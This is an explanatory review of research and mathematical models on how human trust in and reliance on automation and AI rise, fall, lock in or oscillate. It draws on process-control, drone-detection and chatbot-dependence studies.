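# Swings in human trust in automation and AI: evidence, models and remedies

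## How trust and reliance form a feedback loop, and when a loop oscillates

People who supervise an automated system have to decide how much of its work to check. Psychologists and engineers have studied this decision since the 1970s, first in factories and cockpits and more recently among people who use AI. They have found that trust in a system tends to rise while it works and fall when it fails, and that people watch a system less closely when they trust it. Because watching is also how people find failures, trust affects what they see of the system, which in turn affects their trust. It is less clear how this loop behaves over months of use. It might settle, get stuck, or move people back and forth between checking too little and too much.

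For example, an accounts clerk might supervise an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision) that prepares payments to suppliers. For the first month the clerk reads every payment and finds no errors. By the third month the clerk reads one in five. Then the agent sends a payment the clerk hasn't read to a supplier's old bank account, and the clerk learns of the error only when the supplier rings a week later. The clerk goes back to reading every payment, including the routine ones the agent has never got wrong, which takes up most of the time the agent had been saving. After some weeks without errors, the clerk starts to skim again.

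Most of the trouble in this invented story comes from the week between the error and the phone call. The clerk kept approving payments unread during that week, so reports of other errors may keep arriving for days after the clerk has started to check everything. Those reports would make relying on the agent look riskier than it is once every payment is checked.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

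*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still use for definitions, describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. The agent can be any automation or another person. Researchers usually measure this attitude by asking for a rating. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the autopilot on or sending a payment without reading it.

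Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named two ways reliance can go wrong, and human-factors researchers still use their terms. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and they trace much of it to false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. For someone reviewing an AI system's work, overreliance means accepting outputs that should have been checked or rejected, and underreliance means rejecting or redoing outputs that were good enough to use.

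Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They also describe temporal specificity, which matters a great deal for swings. When it is high, a person adjusts their trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment, but when it is low, trust reflects only long-term changes and so lags behind.

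A missed error does not by itself prove overreliance, though many experimenters count it that way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, define overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Those definitions work in an experiment where somebody knows the right answer, but the clerk has to choose what to read before knowing which payments are bad. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, describes a case where an AI's answers are right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and checking them is not worth the effort. Accepting everything is then the best available policy, and a person who follows it will still accept a wrong answer one time in ten. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee's review of research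 on people working with AI, adds that it can make sense to rely on an AI that does a task worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

### Why a trust rating is not a measure of reliance

Researchers cannot reliably infer how people will use a system from how much they say they trust it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since people who doubt the machine but doubt themselves more will often let the machine do the job. Because trust and behaviour can differ, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance strictly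 as an action. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security hole, despite knowing enough to act differently. The programmer might do this to save time, without having much faith in the code.

Trust and reliance are correlated, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following it. Some participants acted on their doubts. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said that AI made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. If such students' trust ratings fell after a bad answer and recovered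 a week later, we couldn't tell from the ratings alone whether they had checked any more answers in between.

Trust ratings are easy to collect, but they also change easily. A record of what people accepted, rejected or checked is much stronger evidence for any claim about cycles.

### A minimal model of the loop

The simple arithmetic model below shows why delay is the dangerous part of the feedback loop. It illustrates how delayed correction behaves and is not a finding about people. Researchers have fitted richer models to the recorded trust of laboratory participants.

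Suppose the clerk has a steady level of reliance, say 80% of payments accepted unread, at which the errors that come to light are about as many as the clerk is willing to put up with. Let u(t) be the departure from that level on working day t. If the clerk accepts 90% unread, u is 10 percentage points; at 75%, u is −5. The rule for the next day is

u(t+1) = u(t) − k·u(t−d)

Here d is the delay in days between accepting a bad payment and finding out that it was bad. The term u(t−d) is how far out of line the clerk was d days ago, when the clerk accepted the bad payments discovered today. The gain, k, is how strongly the clerk reacts to those discoveries. With k = 0.15, a clerk who was 10 points too lax d days ago now cuts unread acceptance by 1.5 points. If the clerk was too strict d days ago, unusually few errors surface now, and the clerk relaxes.

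With no delay at all, the rule shrinks the departure by a fixed fraction each day, and the clerk does not overshoot unless k is greater than 1. A delay of a day or more divides the possible gains into three ranges:

- The return is smooth if k is at most d^d/(d+1)^(d+1).
- Reliance overshoots, and the swings shrink, if k lies between that value and 2cos(πd/(2d+1)).
- Above the second value the swings grow. Exactly at it they neither grow nor shrink, and one full swing takes 4d+2 steps.

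Mathematicians worked out these limits for other purposes. Shen and Stavroulakis (*Oscillation criteria for delay difference equations*, 2001) credit the lower limit to two 1989 papers, which showed that every solution keeps changing sign above it. Kikina and Stavroulakis (*A Survey on the Oscillation of Solutions of First Order Delay Difference Equations*) note that at least one solution does not keep changing sign below it. Matsunaga (*The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, 1999) credits the upper limit to Kuruklis and to Levin and May, whose paper (*A note on difference-delay equations*, 1976) appeared in a journal of population biology.

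Both limits can be found by assuming that the departure is multiplied by the same number λ at every step, so the rule becomes k = λ^d·(1−λ). A smooth return needs a λ between 0 and 1. Over that range, λ^d·(1−λ) has a maximum of d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), at λ = d/(d+1). If k is larger, no steady decline satisfies the rule, and reliance has to swing. The upper limit comes from taking λ to be a complex number of size exactly 1, which describes a swing that keeps its size. The slowest such swing turns through an angle of π/(2d+1) at each step, so a full turn of 2π takes 4d+2 steps. This swing occurs at a gain of 2cos(πd/(2d+1)).

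| Delay d (working days) | Smooth return up to k = | Swings shrink up to k = | Period at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 6 days |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 days |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.077 | 82 days |

A clerk who hears about errors the next day can react fairly sharply without overshooting, but with a month's delay, almost any noticeable reaction overshoots. Once the delay is more than a few days, doubling it roughly halves both limits. At every delay of one day or more, the upper limit is at least four times the lower, so a swing that keeps itself going takes a much stronger reaction than overshooting once or twice.

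The supplier in the story rang a week late, so d = 5. The next table starts with a clerk who has been 10 points above the steady level for six working days, and shows the results for one gain from each range. The figures are percentage points above or below the steady level.

| Day | k = 0.05 (smooth) | k = 0.15 (swings shrink) | k = 0.35 (swings grow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
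| 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| 8 | 6.1 | −1.3 | −14.3 |
| 12 | 4.5 | −3.3 | −6.3 |
| 16 | 3.4 | −2.3 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
| 28 | 1.3 | 1.0 | −23.6 |

In the last column, the clerk passes the right level on day 3 but keeps going down until day 8. The agent hasn't changed in those five days, but the errors coming to light still date from the period of lax checking, and the clerk reacts to them as if they were current. The clerk then overshoots on the way up for the same reason. In the middle column, the clerk makes the same mistake to a lesser degree, and the swing shrinks to a single point after about a month.

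Lee and See had reached the same conclusion in words. They wrote that trust with poor temporal specificity acts as a time delay, which makes reliance unstable and trust more volatile. This delay arises because people are slow to revise their opinions, and in a loop it adds to the delay in the clerk's case, where errors take time to surface.

A loop can also be stable around a bad level. The model describes only departures from the steady level, so if the clerk tolerates far too many errors, a smooth return to that level is a return to overreliance. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026), a mathematical model of public trust with no data behind it, similarly separates stability from desirability. In its model, high trust can be fragile, and low trust can be stable without being desirable.

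### What the model leaves out

The most obvious omission is that reliance cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. If the clerk's steady level is accepting 80% of payments unread, the next peak in the last column, on day 40, would be 113%. Real swings cannot grow like that, so they would probably level off into a cycle of fixed size, with the clerk alternating between checking nearly everything and checking nearly nothing. This is the pattern people have in mind when they talk of trust swinging.

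The model also gives good and bad news equal weight, but people do not. Lee and See conclude that a system's worst behaviour tends to set the level of trust in it, a pattern known as negativity bias. In the model, this means a larger gain for bad news than for good, so reliance would drop quickly and recover slowly. It would spend more time below the steady level than above it, and a short study might record only the drop and the start of the recovery.

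Learning also makes the loop less likely to oscillate, because it lowers the gain or shortens the effective delay. A clerk who hears of a mistake can check its date and reason that it reflects last week's habits. The clerk can also find out what went wrong. In the studies that Lee and See review, a lasting fault reduced trust only until the operators understood it and could work around it, and a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. A clerk who learns that the agent fails on suppliers who have recently changed banks will check those payments and leave the rest alone.

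Chance also makes it harder to tell whether a loop sustains its own swings. An agent that gets one payment in a hundred wrong will sometimes make three mistakes in a week and then none for two months. Each cluster of mistakes disturbs the person's trust again, so swings that would otherwise die out can seem, in a long record, to continue indefinitely.

The model's most important omission is that people who stop using a system may also stop seeing how it performs. In the model, the clerk learns of errors whatever the clerk does. Lee and See describe the resulting trap, in which people do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and gain no reason to trust it more. The strength of this effect depends on the kind of automation. A system that highlights possible targets on a screen keeps showing its suggestions to someone who ignores them, and that person can notice if they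 improve. An operator who runs a pump by hand cannot see how well its automatic controller would have run it.

This produces two patterns that the simple model cannot. The first is hysteresis, a gap between the level of trust at which people stop using a system and the level at which they resume. The clerk might switch the agent off on believing that it gets fewer than 95% of payments right, and refuse to switch it back on until convinced that the figure is above 99%. Between those levels, the clerk keeps doing whatever they were doing before. The second pattern is lock-in, where people stay in heavy use or in disuse because their choice keeps them from seeing the evidence that would change it. Lee and See suggest that a slight difference in first impressions may lead one operator to rely on the automation and gain trust in it, while another works by hand and loses trust in it. The National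 Academies committee describes a pattern consistent with this: after highly reliable automation fails, people split into two groups by how much they trust it, and differences in how trusting they were beforehand do not explain the split well.

Lock-in also happens at high levels of trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer always, half the time, or never. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Those who got no such feedback followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Without feedback there was effectively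 no loop, and people had no way to correct excessive reliance. Even with feedback, reliance mostly started high and fell as errors accumulated, rather than oscillating.

Biswas builds the same asymmetry into a simulation of 400 users, who at each step solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or check it. Checking shows users how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked leaves them with a less precise and more favourable impression. When users can also see and copy colleagues who skip checks, overreliance rises from about 0.30 to 0.51 on the simulation's scale. A simplified version of the equations predicts hysteresis if choices respond sharply enough to colleagues' behaviour and the advantage of checking lies within a certain band. The full simulation met the first condition but showed no hysteresis, which Biswas attributes to differences between users, random variation, and an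 advantage of checking that kept shifting. The theory therefore doesn't justify assuming hysteresis without evidence from the records.

Hysteresis can also help to drive a cycle. A thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one, so the room keeps warming and cooling between the two. People's reliance on a system could cycle in the same way if their trust wore away during heavy use and recovered during disuse. But trust can recover only if some evidence of good performance reaches them while they are not using the system. Without that evidence, the first serious drop in trust leads to lock-in, and they do not return to the system. Much therefore depends on whether someone who has stopped relying on a system can still see what it would have done.

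### Three tests for a cycle

Cases where trust falls after a failure and then recovers are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that the loop oscillates. Three tests distinguish this pattern from a cycle that the loop itself sustains.

Evidence of a feedback loop has to show changes in reliance as well as in trust ratings. Measures of reliance include the share of outputs people accepted unread, how often they took manual control, and how many actions they approved without looking. If ratings go up and down but behaviour doesn't change, people's exposure to failures doesn't change either, so the loop isn't closed.

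If the feedback loop is oscillating, reliance should fall below its steady level, rise above it, and then repeat the pattern. A single dip and a return to the old level is a smooth recovery. Swings produced by the loop should also take longer when errors take longer to surface. Testing for this requires long records. With a week's delay, one full swing takes about a month, so an hour-long laboratory study can capture a cycle only if participants discover errors within minutes.

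Changes in the system's own reliability can look like swings in trust. If an agent gets worse in March and better in May, people who check its work more in March and less in May are well calibrated, but their behaviour follows the same pattern as a swing. Experimenters can hold reliability fixed or vary it on a known schedule, but outside the laboratory it rarely stays constant. A company may change the model behind its agent several times a year, and unless someone has measured the error rate before and after each change, nobody can tell whether staff were responding to a change in the software or their trust was swinging independently of it.

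## The simulated pasteurisation plant and the reliance model built on it

Much of what researchers know about how trust changes from one trial to the next goes back to a simulated pasteurisation plant that John Lee and Neville Moray used in the early 1990s. Participants ran the plant through two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, report that each participant in the 1992 experiment completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Lee and Moray introduced faults on trials 26 and 40 that stopped the pump from responding accurately. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, add that one fault lasted a single trial,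 while the other affected every trial of a day.

Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell a long way after each fault, though neither the fall nor the recovery happened all at once. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that brief and continuous faults both affected trust over several trials. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) cites the 1992 experiment as a case where trust did not fully recover after the pump's automation improved. The record shows no sign of trust rising past its old level and falling again.

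The plant was a poor place to look for such a cycle, though. Lee and Moray scheduled the faults in advance, so operators could not cause more of them by checking too little. Bad output also showed up in the trial that produced it, without the delay that made the payments clerk overshoot.

Before the experiment, participants read that they would "be asked to assess the plant's performance based on four criteria": predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Dekarske and colleagues warn that this wording may have led people to tie their trust closely to the plant's performance and ignore outside causes. Someone following the instruction would give the plant lower ratings after a bad trial even if they intended to keep using it in the same way.

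### The equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series equation to the ratings. Dekarske and colleagues give its form:

Trust(t) = φ₁·Trust(t−1) + A₁·Performance(t) + A₁φ₂·Performance(t−1) + A₂·Fault(t) + A₂φ₃·Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, Performance is the plant's output, Fault is the size of the pump fault and a(t) is random variation. The coefficients A₁ and A₂ set how strongly output and faults affect trust, while φ₂ and φ₃ adjust for the previous trial.

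The carry-over term, φ₁·Trust(t−1), is the part of the last rating that carries over into the next one. If φ₁ were 0, trust would depend only on the current trial and the one before it, while if it were close to 1, a bad trial would lower the ratings for many trials afterwards. Gao and Lee took a value of 0.5 for the inertia of trust from this experiment. At that value, ignoring the other terms, half of a drop in trust remains after one trial, a quarter after two and about 6% after four.

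This equation cannot produce a cycle by itself. When φ₁ lies between 0 and 1, any departure from the usual level fades without changing sign. With steady output and no faults, trust settles at A₁(1+φ₂)·Performance/(1−φ₁) and stays there apart from random variation. An equation that also included trust from two trials back could swing, because the two carry-over terms can have opposite effects. Lee and Moray tested for such longer carry-over, but adding terms from two or three trials back did not improve the fit, according to Raeth and Reising's (1998) US Air Force report, *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*. This is fairly good evidence that the ratings did not cycle by themselves, at least when people could see failures straight away.

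The equation covers only half of the loop. It calculates trust from output and faults, but doesn't describe how trust changes the way a person runs the plant. It also puts no limits on trust. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) compared an adapted version with a model that represents trust as a Beta distribution, and the Beta model predicted people's ratings better. One likely reason is that trust in an unchanging system tends to stabilise with experience, whereas the linear equation keeps adjusting trust by the same rule and can go past the end of the scale.

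### One or two failures

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) also found that failures affected trust more than successes did, using a multitasking simulation called AutoCAMS. According to Yang and colleagues, participants had 20 successful interactions with the automation and one or two failures, and rated their trust five times. Trust fell sharply after the failures. Manzey and colleagues explained this with two feedback loops, one in which success raises trust and one in which failure lowers it. The loops explain why trust rises or falls, but they do not imply that it will keep moving back and forth. Five ratings would also be too few to show a cycle.

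A single failure after a long run of successes is also surprising, which might explain part of the drop, so Yang and colleagues made failures common. Their 75 participants did 40 picture-recognition trials with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust after each trial. Failures still changed the ratings more than successes did. Trust also fell more after a failure when the person's final answer was wrong.

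An agent's bad payment leads to a bad outcome only if the clerk fails to catch it before it goes out. If the laboratory result carries over, the same error would therefore provoke a stronger reaction when checking has been lax. The feedback loop's gain would then rise just as reliance was becoming excessive, making overshoot more likely.

### Trust minus self-confidence

In 1994, Lee and Moray modelled the use of automation with both trust and self-confidence, because trust alone did not explain who used the automatic controls. People tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and manual control otherwise.

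Lee reports that, for the plant's three automatic controllers, a time-series model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. A further experiment gave similar results under different fault conditions, and the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

According to Gao and Lee, people's use of automatic control depended on their earlier use as well as on the difference between their trust and self-confidence, so they tended to carry on with whatever they were already doing. They also seldom mixed automatic and manual control within a trial. A small change in attitude could therefore leave behaviour unchanged for some time and then switch a person from full automatic to full manual control, so a gradual decline in trust ratings would appear as a sudden switch in a log of the controls.

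In other plant experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray also found that operators used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. Operators monitored automation less when they trusted it, and Lee likewise found that they looked more often at controllers they did not trust. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two later process-control experiments. Trust was related to task allocation in the same way with a human partner, but less strongly.

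### Gao and Lee's closed loop

Gao and Lee combined trust, self-confidence and the choice of control in a model where each decision affects what the operator sees next. They extended decision field theory, a psychological model in which a preference builds up as someone considers their options, until it is strong enough to settle the choice. Their version repeats this process over many decisions.

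The model begins with two beliefs, one about how well the automation performs and another about how well the operator performs by hand. Each follows the same pair of rules. When the operator can see the performance, C, the belief B moves towards it:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)·[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

When the operator cannot see it, the belief drifts back towards its starting value:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀)·[B(0) − B(n−1)]

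The parameter b₁ describes how clearly the display shows performance. The operator can read performance perfectly when b₁ is 1 and hardly at all when it is 100. The parameter b₀ sets how slowly the operator returns to their first impression once they stop getting information.

Beliefs then feed into trust (T) and self-confidence (SC), which lag behind them:

T(n) = (1−s)·T(n−1) + s·B_A(n) + ε

SC(n) = (1−s)·SC(n−1) + s·B_M(n) + ε

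The subscripts A and M stand for automatic and manual control, and ε is random variation, drawn separately for each equation. A larger s means that trust responds faster to new beliefs. The operator's preference for automation is the difference between the two attitudes:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and one working manually switches back when P rises above θ. Between those limits, operators keep using their current mode. This hysteresis reproduces the inertia and the all-or-nothing choices that Lee and Moray observed.

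### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from a 2002 experiment by K. A. See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant for 38 trials of four minutes each. Some heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. See introduced growing faults in the automatic controls on one day and in the manual controls on another. With s = 0.5, b₀ = 50 and θ = 0.27, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance across the four conditions.

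Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures are a weaker test of the model than they appear. Their own checks show that the data support the threshold much more strongly than inertia. In the condition where the full model reached 79%, the fit fell to 6% with no threshold, because the simulated operators kept switching between controls, and to 4% with a threshold of 0.7, because they never changed their first choice. Setting s to 1, which removes inertia, still gave 77%.

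The data provide almost no evidence about the drift back to a first impression. Setting b₀ to 50 improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not at all in the other three. Every trial also began under automatic control, so people had little chance to lose sight of the automation's performance, and Gao and Lee treated it as always visible. The drift and the loss of information determine whether their model recovers, locks in or cycles, so its predictions about these outcomes are largely untested.

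### A short run: recovery or lock-in

A run with invented performance figures shows the effect of visibility. Suppose an operator's manual performance is a steady 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator knows this. The automation normally performs at 0.9. The operator's first impression of it was 0.7, but long use has raised their trust to 0.9. At step 1 a fault cuts the automation's performance to 0.1, and an engineer repairs it in time for step 4. The run keeps Gao and Lee's values for s, b₀ and θ, assumes a perfectly clear display (b₁ = 1) and leaves out the random variation.

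| Step | Automation's performance | Preference if always visible | Control in use | Preference if visible only in use | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | automatic | 0.40 | automatic |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | automatic | 0.00 | automatic |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.20 | automatic | −0.20 | automatic |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.30 | manual | −0.30 | manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | manual | −0.34 | manual |
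| 6 | 0.9 | 0.23 | manual | −0.36 | manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.31 | automatic | −0.36 | manual |
| 54 | 0.9 | 0.40 | automatic | −0.02 | manual |
| 204 | 0.9 | 0.40 | automatic | 0.19 | manual |

In both cases trust falls gradually, so the operator relies on the faulty automation for three steps and switches to manual control just as the repair takes effect. If the operator can still see what the automation would have done, trust recovers and manual control lasts only three steps. The operator then has overrelied once and underrelied once before the loop settles.

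If the automation reveals its performance only when someone uses it, the operator never learns of the repair. The operator's belief drifts back towards the first impression of 0.7, so the preference approaches 0.2 and never reaches the 0.27 needed to switch back. The operator is locked into working by hand, although the automation is much better. With a slightly better first impression of 0.8, the operator would try the automation again after 157 steps of manual control. In the full model, random variation would also prompt a retry eventually, so the lock-in would be long but not permanent.

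Gao and Lee found the same contrast when they simulated both kinds of automation, and suggested that it could explain why experiments have produced different results on recovery. People were slow to regain trust in Lee and Moray's pump, but in other studies they went back to automation promptly after it recovered. The explanation is plausible, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

### A cycle at constant reliability

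Gao and Lee's equations can also produce a sustained cycle, though their paper does not report one. This happens with the settings of the second case if the automation always performs at 0.1 and the operator's first impression of it was 0.9. The operator tries the automation for three steps, finds it much worse than manual control and stops using it. Over the next 91 steps, the bad experience fades and the first impression returns, until the operator tries again. Without random variation, this repeats every 94 steps, although neither the automation nor the operator's skill changes.

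For such a cycle to occur when the operator knows their own manual performance, the automation's true performance must be more than θ below that level, and the operator's first impression of the automation must be more than θ above it. Each trial of the automation then lowers the operator's trust, which recovers during the next period of manual control.

Operators who misjudge their own skill can also switch back and forth between manual and automatic control when the automation is better. If they see how well they perform manually only while working by hand, they may abandon a good controller because they remember themselves as more capable than they are. They then find their manual performance disappointing and return to the automation. This repeats only if the automation's performance is more than θ below their first impression of their own skill, and their actual skill is more than θ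 below their first impression of the automation.

This mechanism differs from the clerk's delayed errors. It works like a thermostat, with forgetting in place of the falling temperature. It also depends on the doubtful assumption that someone who has watched a machine fail gradually returns to what they thought before they used it. That might happen with a tool someone tries once or twice a year, but it is less plausible for an operator who remembers exactly why they switched the controller off. See's data don't favour this assumption over one in which the belief stays where the failure left it. In that case, the cycle stops after the first attempt.

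Other models of trust in automation offer even less support for a cycle. In both Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model, trust settles when performance is steady. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a set of linear equations that switches between modes, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. Performance and the environment drive trust in this model, but trust does not affect performance or what the supervisor sees. Trust can therefore rise and fall with the system's reliability, but reliance cannot sustain a swing.

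### Trust collapse and chatbot dependence

Two recent models apply feedback to whole populations, and neither reports a sustained cycle. The first, *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, concerns public trust in AI that makes decisions about matters such as welfare. Its premise is that controversies reduce trust and that falling trust leads to more controversies. People also influence one another and partly hold on to their initial views. For a single person, the model reduces to two equations:

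T(t+1) = aw·T(t) + b·S(t) + constant

S(t+1) = α·T(t) + (γ+β)·S(t) + constant

T is trust and S is the intensity of controversy. The products and sums of coefficients describe how much of each carries over from one step to the next, and b and α describe how each affects the other. The long-run behaviour depends on two numbers, λ, which give the factors by which departures from the steady state can grow or shrink at each step:

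λ = ½·[(aw + γ + β) ± √((aw − γ − β)² + 4αb)]

Slow swings require a negative quantity under the square root, so the product αb has to be negative. If controversy lowers trust and lost trust causes controversy, b and α are both negative and their product is positive. Trust then either settles or diverges. Even if the product were negative, swings would shrink or grow over time except at one exact setting of the coefficients, because the equations are linear.

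The simulations show some early oscillation, which dies out. The feedback between trust and controversy is unlikely to be the cause, because α is only 0.005 in those runs and the magnitude of b never exceeds 0.05. The oscillation more probably comes from simulated people with random starting views adjusting to one another.

The model's instability has little to do with trust. Trust and controversy become unstable once β reaches about 0.50 with γ at 0.5, or once γ reaches about 0.70 with β at 0.3. In both cases β and γ add up to about 1, at which point controversy sustains itself even without falling trust. In the runs that vary β, b is also positive, so controversy raises trust. When those runs become unstable, trust rises sharply instead of collapsing. The model isn't based on data, so it is weak evidence about how real trust collapses.

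Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* models people who turn to chatbots for advice and emotional support. It divides the population into casual users, dependent users and people who rely mainly on other humans. It also includes a variable called relational capital, which measures how much trusted and satisfying human support is available. AI use erodes relational capital, and contact with people rebuilds it. In Wang's example, when relational capital falls from its maximum to zero, the rate at which existing users draw in others rises from about 0.25 to 0.85, and the rate at which dependent users give up falls from 0.50 to 0.05.

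This produces two stable outcomes. In one, nobody relies on AI for support. In the other, 48% of people are dependent users, another 26% use it casually, and relational capital is 0.29. A small increase in use fades away, but a large enough shock, such as a sudden loss of human support, moves the population into heavy use, where it remains. Small departures from the heavy-use state shrink without oscillating.

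The model also predicts hysteresis. When relational capital is intact, a small group of users grows only if each user draws in more than one other on average. Once heavy use is established, it can persist until that average falls to about 0.69. A dependent population could therefore stay dependent under conditions in which dependence would not have spread from a small group.

Wang chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to data. The paper cites a four-week randomised study in which people who chose to use a chatbot more were also lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. That is consistent with the proposed feedback, but it cannot show that a population has two stable states, and lonelier people may have used the chatbot more. The equations also contain no term for the quality of the chatbot's advice, so users in the model never find a mistake to react to.

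## Drone and robot experiments that record trust after every trial

The most direct evidence that some people's trust fluctuates comes from experiments in which participants rate their trust in a machine after every trial, up to a hundred times in about an hour. X. Jessie Yang's group at the University of Michigan ran several of these experiments. In a typical session, the participant steers simulated drones while an automated detector checks the drones' photographs for threats. After each alert, the participant rates their trust in the detector with a slider. Such frequent ratings can show rises and falls that a handful of ratings would miss.

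### How the Beta model turns successes and failures into trust

The group analyses these ratings with the Beta model, which Guo and Yang introduced in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It has two running totals, α for good experience with the system and β for bad. Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. Predicted trust is the good share of the total:

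predicted trust = α/(α+β)

Both totals start above zero because people have expectations before they begin. The starting totals and the two weights differ from person to person, and researchers estimate them from each person's ratings.

Suppose someone starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and both weights are 1. Predicted trust is 0.60, and a failure on the first trial lowers it to 6/11, or about 0.55. Much later the same person's totals might be 60 and 40. Predicted trust is again 0.60, but a failure now lowers it only to 60/101, or 0.594. In general, one failure lowers predicted trust by

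α·w_f / [(α+β)·(α+β+w_f)]

As evidence accumulates, the bottom of this fraction grows much faster than the top, so each new failure matters less. The same is true of successes. If the system's reliability stays at r, predicted trust settles at

r·w_s / [r·w_s + (1−r)·w_f]

This level may be badly calibrated. It is 0.67 for a person who gives failures twice the weight of successes when using a system that is right 80% of the time. If we can read the ratings as estimates of reliability, that person ends up too distrustful and stays that way, without swings in trust.

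Guo and Yang chose this kind of model partly because earlier work had found that average trust stabilises with experience, so its prediction that trust settles isn't an independent discovery. The model fitted most of the 39 people in their data, whose ratings varied early in the session and then steadied. However, the detector's reliability never changed during a session, and participants learned immediately whether it had been right.

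The model would predict trust poorly if reliability changed, because it never gives old evidence less weight. The group later published average values for its best-fitted participants. With those values, after 100 trials in which a detector was right 66% of the time, the detector would have to fail 99 times in a row to bring predicted trust down to 0.5. It's hard to believe that anyone's trust would fall so slowly, and the operators of Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant lost much of their trust after a single fault.

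### Three types of trust dynamics

Some of the 39 participants did not fit the model. Four reported very low trust almost throughout, and some others gave ratings that were far from the predictions. Guo and Yang therefore used a standard clustering method to group all the participants by their average trust in the drones and by how far their ratings were from the predictions. They called the three resulting groups Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators. The first group is named after Bayesian updating, the statistical rule for revising a belief as evidence comes in.

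*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) is the largest test of this grouping, with 130 participants who each completed 100 trials. In each ten-second trial, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target and also had to report whether any of four photographs showed a person. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so they could lose points on the joystick task while looking at the photographs. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could either act on this without looking or switch displays to check. They then learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

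The detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the participant. Earlier work had estimated that such an aid becomes useful at about 70%. At the lowest setting, 36 of the 44 "Danger" alerts were false. Even so, most participants fell into the first group, and the mix of types did not differ significantly across this narrow range of reliability.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
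|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical gap between rating and prediction (0–1 scale) | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Starting α and β | 231.93 and 128.35 | 71.78 and 335.22 | 3.83 and 3.47 |
| Weights w_s and w_f | 2.21 and 1.88 | 0.43 and 6.48 | 0.04 and 0.07 |
| Predicted trust at the start | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Fall in predicted trust after one failure | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Expected spread of ratings (standard deviation) | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.173 |
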